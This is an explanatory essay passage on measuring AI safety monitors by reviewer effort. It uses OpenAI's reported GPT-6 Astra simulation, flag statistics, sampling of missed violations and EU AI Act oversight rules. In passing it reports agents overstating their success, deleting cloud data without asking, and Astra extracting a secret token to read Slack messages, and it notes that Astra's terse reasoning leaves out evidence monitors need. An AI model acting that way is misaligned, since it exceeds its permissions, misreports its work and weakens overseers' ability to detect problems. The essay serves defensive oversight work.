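OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that in September 2026 the company extended this kind of monitoring to all customer work in which its new model, GPT-6 Astra, uses tools. A simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how many alerts a monitor can produce. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last step, had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final step, and ran its monitor on the results.

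| Monitor's rating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Severity 3 or 4 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 only | 0 tasks | 0 tasks |

Low-severity behaviour includes overstating confidence and claiming more success than the agent achieved. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Severity 4 covers behaviour that appears to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

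The workload depends heavily on the severity cutoff. If checking a record takes ten minutes, reviewing Astra's 34 most serious flags would take less than six hours. Adding the roughly 7,400 tasks at severity 1 or 2 would take about another 1,230 hours.

These are counts of flags, not confirmed violations. OpenAI reports that, outside synthetic tests, the monitor has assigned severity 4 only by mistake. When real cases are extremely rare, even a good monitor's most serious alerts can all be false.

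Some severity 3 flags would also take a while to check. In one example, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. That was a violation if the user hadn't given permission, so a reviewer may have to read the whole conversation to be sure.

Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, but it did not necessarily commit 53% fewer violations. OpenAI also found Astra's behaviour harder to monitor, partly because its chains of thought are shorter and often leave out evidence that a monitor needs. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the monitor raises no false alarms and catches 80% of Sol's violations but only 60% of Astra's. The flags would then imply about 91 violations by Sol and 57 by Astra, a reduction of 38%. Comparing flag counts therefore also requires an estimate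 of the monitor's recall for each model.

### Why ROC area says little about rare harm

Since ROC area is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in the right order, the average number of harmless records that rank above a harmful one is

(1 − ROC area) × number of harmless records.

If an agent system produces a million records and 100 of them are harmful, even a ranking with a ROC area of 0.99 puts about 10,000 harmless records above the average harmful one.

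Two monitors with the same ROC area of 0.99 can lead a team to find very different numbers of harmful records. Monitor X ranks 99 of the 100 harmful records at the very top and one at the very bottom. Monitor Y ranks all 100 just below the highest-scoring 1% of harmless records. A team that can read 500 records finds 99 harmful ones with monitor X and none with monitor Y.

Popt computed over the whole curve has the same weakness, because it also averages over budgets that no team will have. Recall at the team's actual budget shows the difference between the two monitors.

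Measures that combine the true positive rate (the share of harmful records flagged) with the true negative rate (the share of harmless records left unflagged) have a related problem, because they do not depend on prevalence. OpenAI uses one of these, g-mean², to summarise how well monitors detect misbehaviour in its tests. Such measures are useful for comparing models on a fixed test, but a monitor that flags 90% of harmful records and 1% of harmless ones gets the same g-mean² at any prevalence. About 99% of its flags are correct if half of the records are harmful, but fewer than 1% are correct if one in 10,000 is harmful.

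### What an effort-aware evaluation would report

An effort-aware evaluation of a monitor starts from the number of hours that people have for review. It would report:

- the number of problems that reviewers confirm per hour within that budget
- how long each record takes to review, including false alarms
- how much weight each level of severity gets
- an estimate of the problems that the monitor misses, based on random inspection.

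The table shows how review time and severity affect the order of three flagged records. The weights reflect a team's view that a serious violation matters 20 or 50 times as much as a misleading report of success.

| Flagged record | Review time | *p* | Weight *w* | *p* per hour | *w* × *p* per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false claim that tests passed | 5 minutes | 0.50 | 1 | 6.0 | 6 |
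| Possible deletion of files outside the task | 15 minutes | 0.30 | 20 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Possible misuse of a credential in a day-long run | 60 minutes | 0.40 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |

Weighting the cases by severity moves the trivial case from first to last and puts the deletion first. Without weights, the credential case comes last. A scale such as OpenAI's ranks the severity levels, but a team still has to decide how many cases at one level count as much as one case at another.

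Ranking by *p*/*c* moves long records down the list, just as it does long code changes. This matters especially for agents, because OpenAI found new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. A monitor can reduce review time by pointing to the suspicious passage. But a reviewer who reads only that passage may miss a problem that depends on the whole sequence, so the team should measure how often such reviewers reach the right verdict. It can also set aside some review hours for long runs.

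Estimating what the monitor misses takes a lot of reviewing when harm is rare. In the Astra simulation, the monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and 54,184 tasks had no such flag. If reviewers read 300 of those unflagged tasks at random and found no serious violation, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the monitor missed fewer than about 540 violations, which is 16 times the number of flags. To show at the same confidence that it missed fewer than 34, they would need to read about 4,800 tasks at random and find no serious violation. At ten minutes each, that would take 800 hours.

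A team can sample more efficiently by reading a larger share of the tasks with mild ratings than of those with no flag. It could read 10% of the tasks rated severity 1 or 2 and 1% of the unflagged tasks, which is about 1,200 records or 200 hours. Each violation found would count as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second. This helps if most of the missed violations received a mild rating. If they were unflagged, each one found would add 100 to the estimate, which would remain very uncertain.

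Measuring recall with planted cases takes less effort, and OpenAI uses synthetic ones to validate its monitor. But planted cases cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to plant, so they cannot replace the random sample.

### AI assistance for reviewers

To lower *c*, an AI assistant can summarise a record, explain a code change or list possible problems before a person starts reading. This does not always work. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, even a fully correct review saved reviewers no time.

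Summaries of agent records can save reviewers time but also hide problems. Suppose reading a full record takes 60 minutes and the reviewer notices 80% of violations, while reading a summary takes 10 minutes and the reviewer notices 40%. If 5% of records contain a violation, a reviewer with 60 hours can read 60 full records and find 2.4 violations on average, or read 360 summaries and find 7.2. But if the summaries consistently leave out one kind of violation, a team that reads only summaries will never find it.

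The main risk of adding more automated checks is that they may miss the same problems. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 problems, and an assistant then checks everything the detector did not flag. The assistant also catches 80% of problems overall. If their misses are independent, the assistant finds 16 of the remaining 20. If both rely on similar models trained on similar data, it might find only five.

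Research on scientific peer review gives some evidence that AI reviewers overlap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for an AI reviewer and a human. So a second AI reviewer adds less new criticism than a human does, although some of the overlap may reflect correct criticisms that both found. The AI reviewers were still useful additions, since 82% of the points that only they raised were correct.

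Reviewers see the same limits in practice. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey conducted after AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to its usual process. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49% agreed that the reviews had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. Both studies concern papers, so the figures may not carry over to code or agent records.

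A team that uses assistants can still measure what they miss if reviewers read the random sample in full, without the assistant's summaries. In the example above, sampling with summaries would reveal only half as many missed violations as sampling with full records, because the estimate would exclude violations the assistant left out of its summaries. Using an assistant built on a different model from the detector may also help, but the team should check on real cases whether the two make different mistakes.

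### What the EU requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers certain sensitive uses and products, so it does not apply to every coding assistant or agent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

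Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
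- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The article does not specify how many cases an overseer must inspect, how long each inspection should take or what miss rate is acceptable. Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and one overseer needs two minutes to check each. In eight hours the overseer can check 240, or 12%. The power to override any decision is of little use for the other 88% unless something flags the bad ones. A provider could therefore use effort-aware measures as evidence that oversight is effective, although the article does not require them.

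Awareness of automation bias may also do little by itself to prevent it, because an overseer who knows about the bias in general may not notice its effect on a particular decision. Similarly, most participants in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues did not think file order had affected what they found.

The most specific requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, a second check reduces the share that gets through from 30% to 9%, at up to twice the effort. The benefit is smaller if both people see the same misleading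 confidence score.
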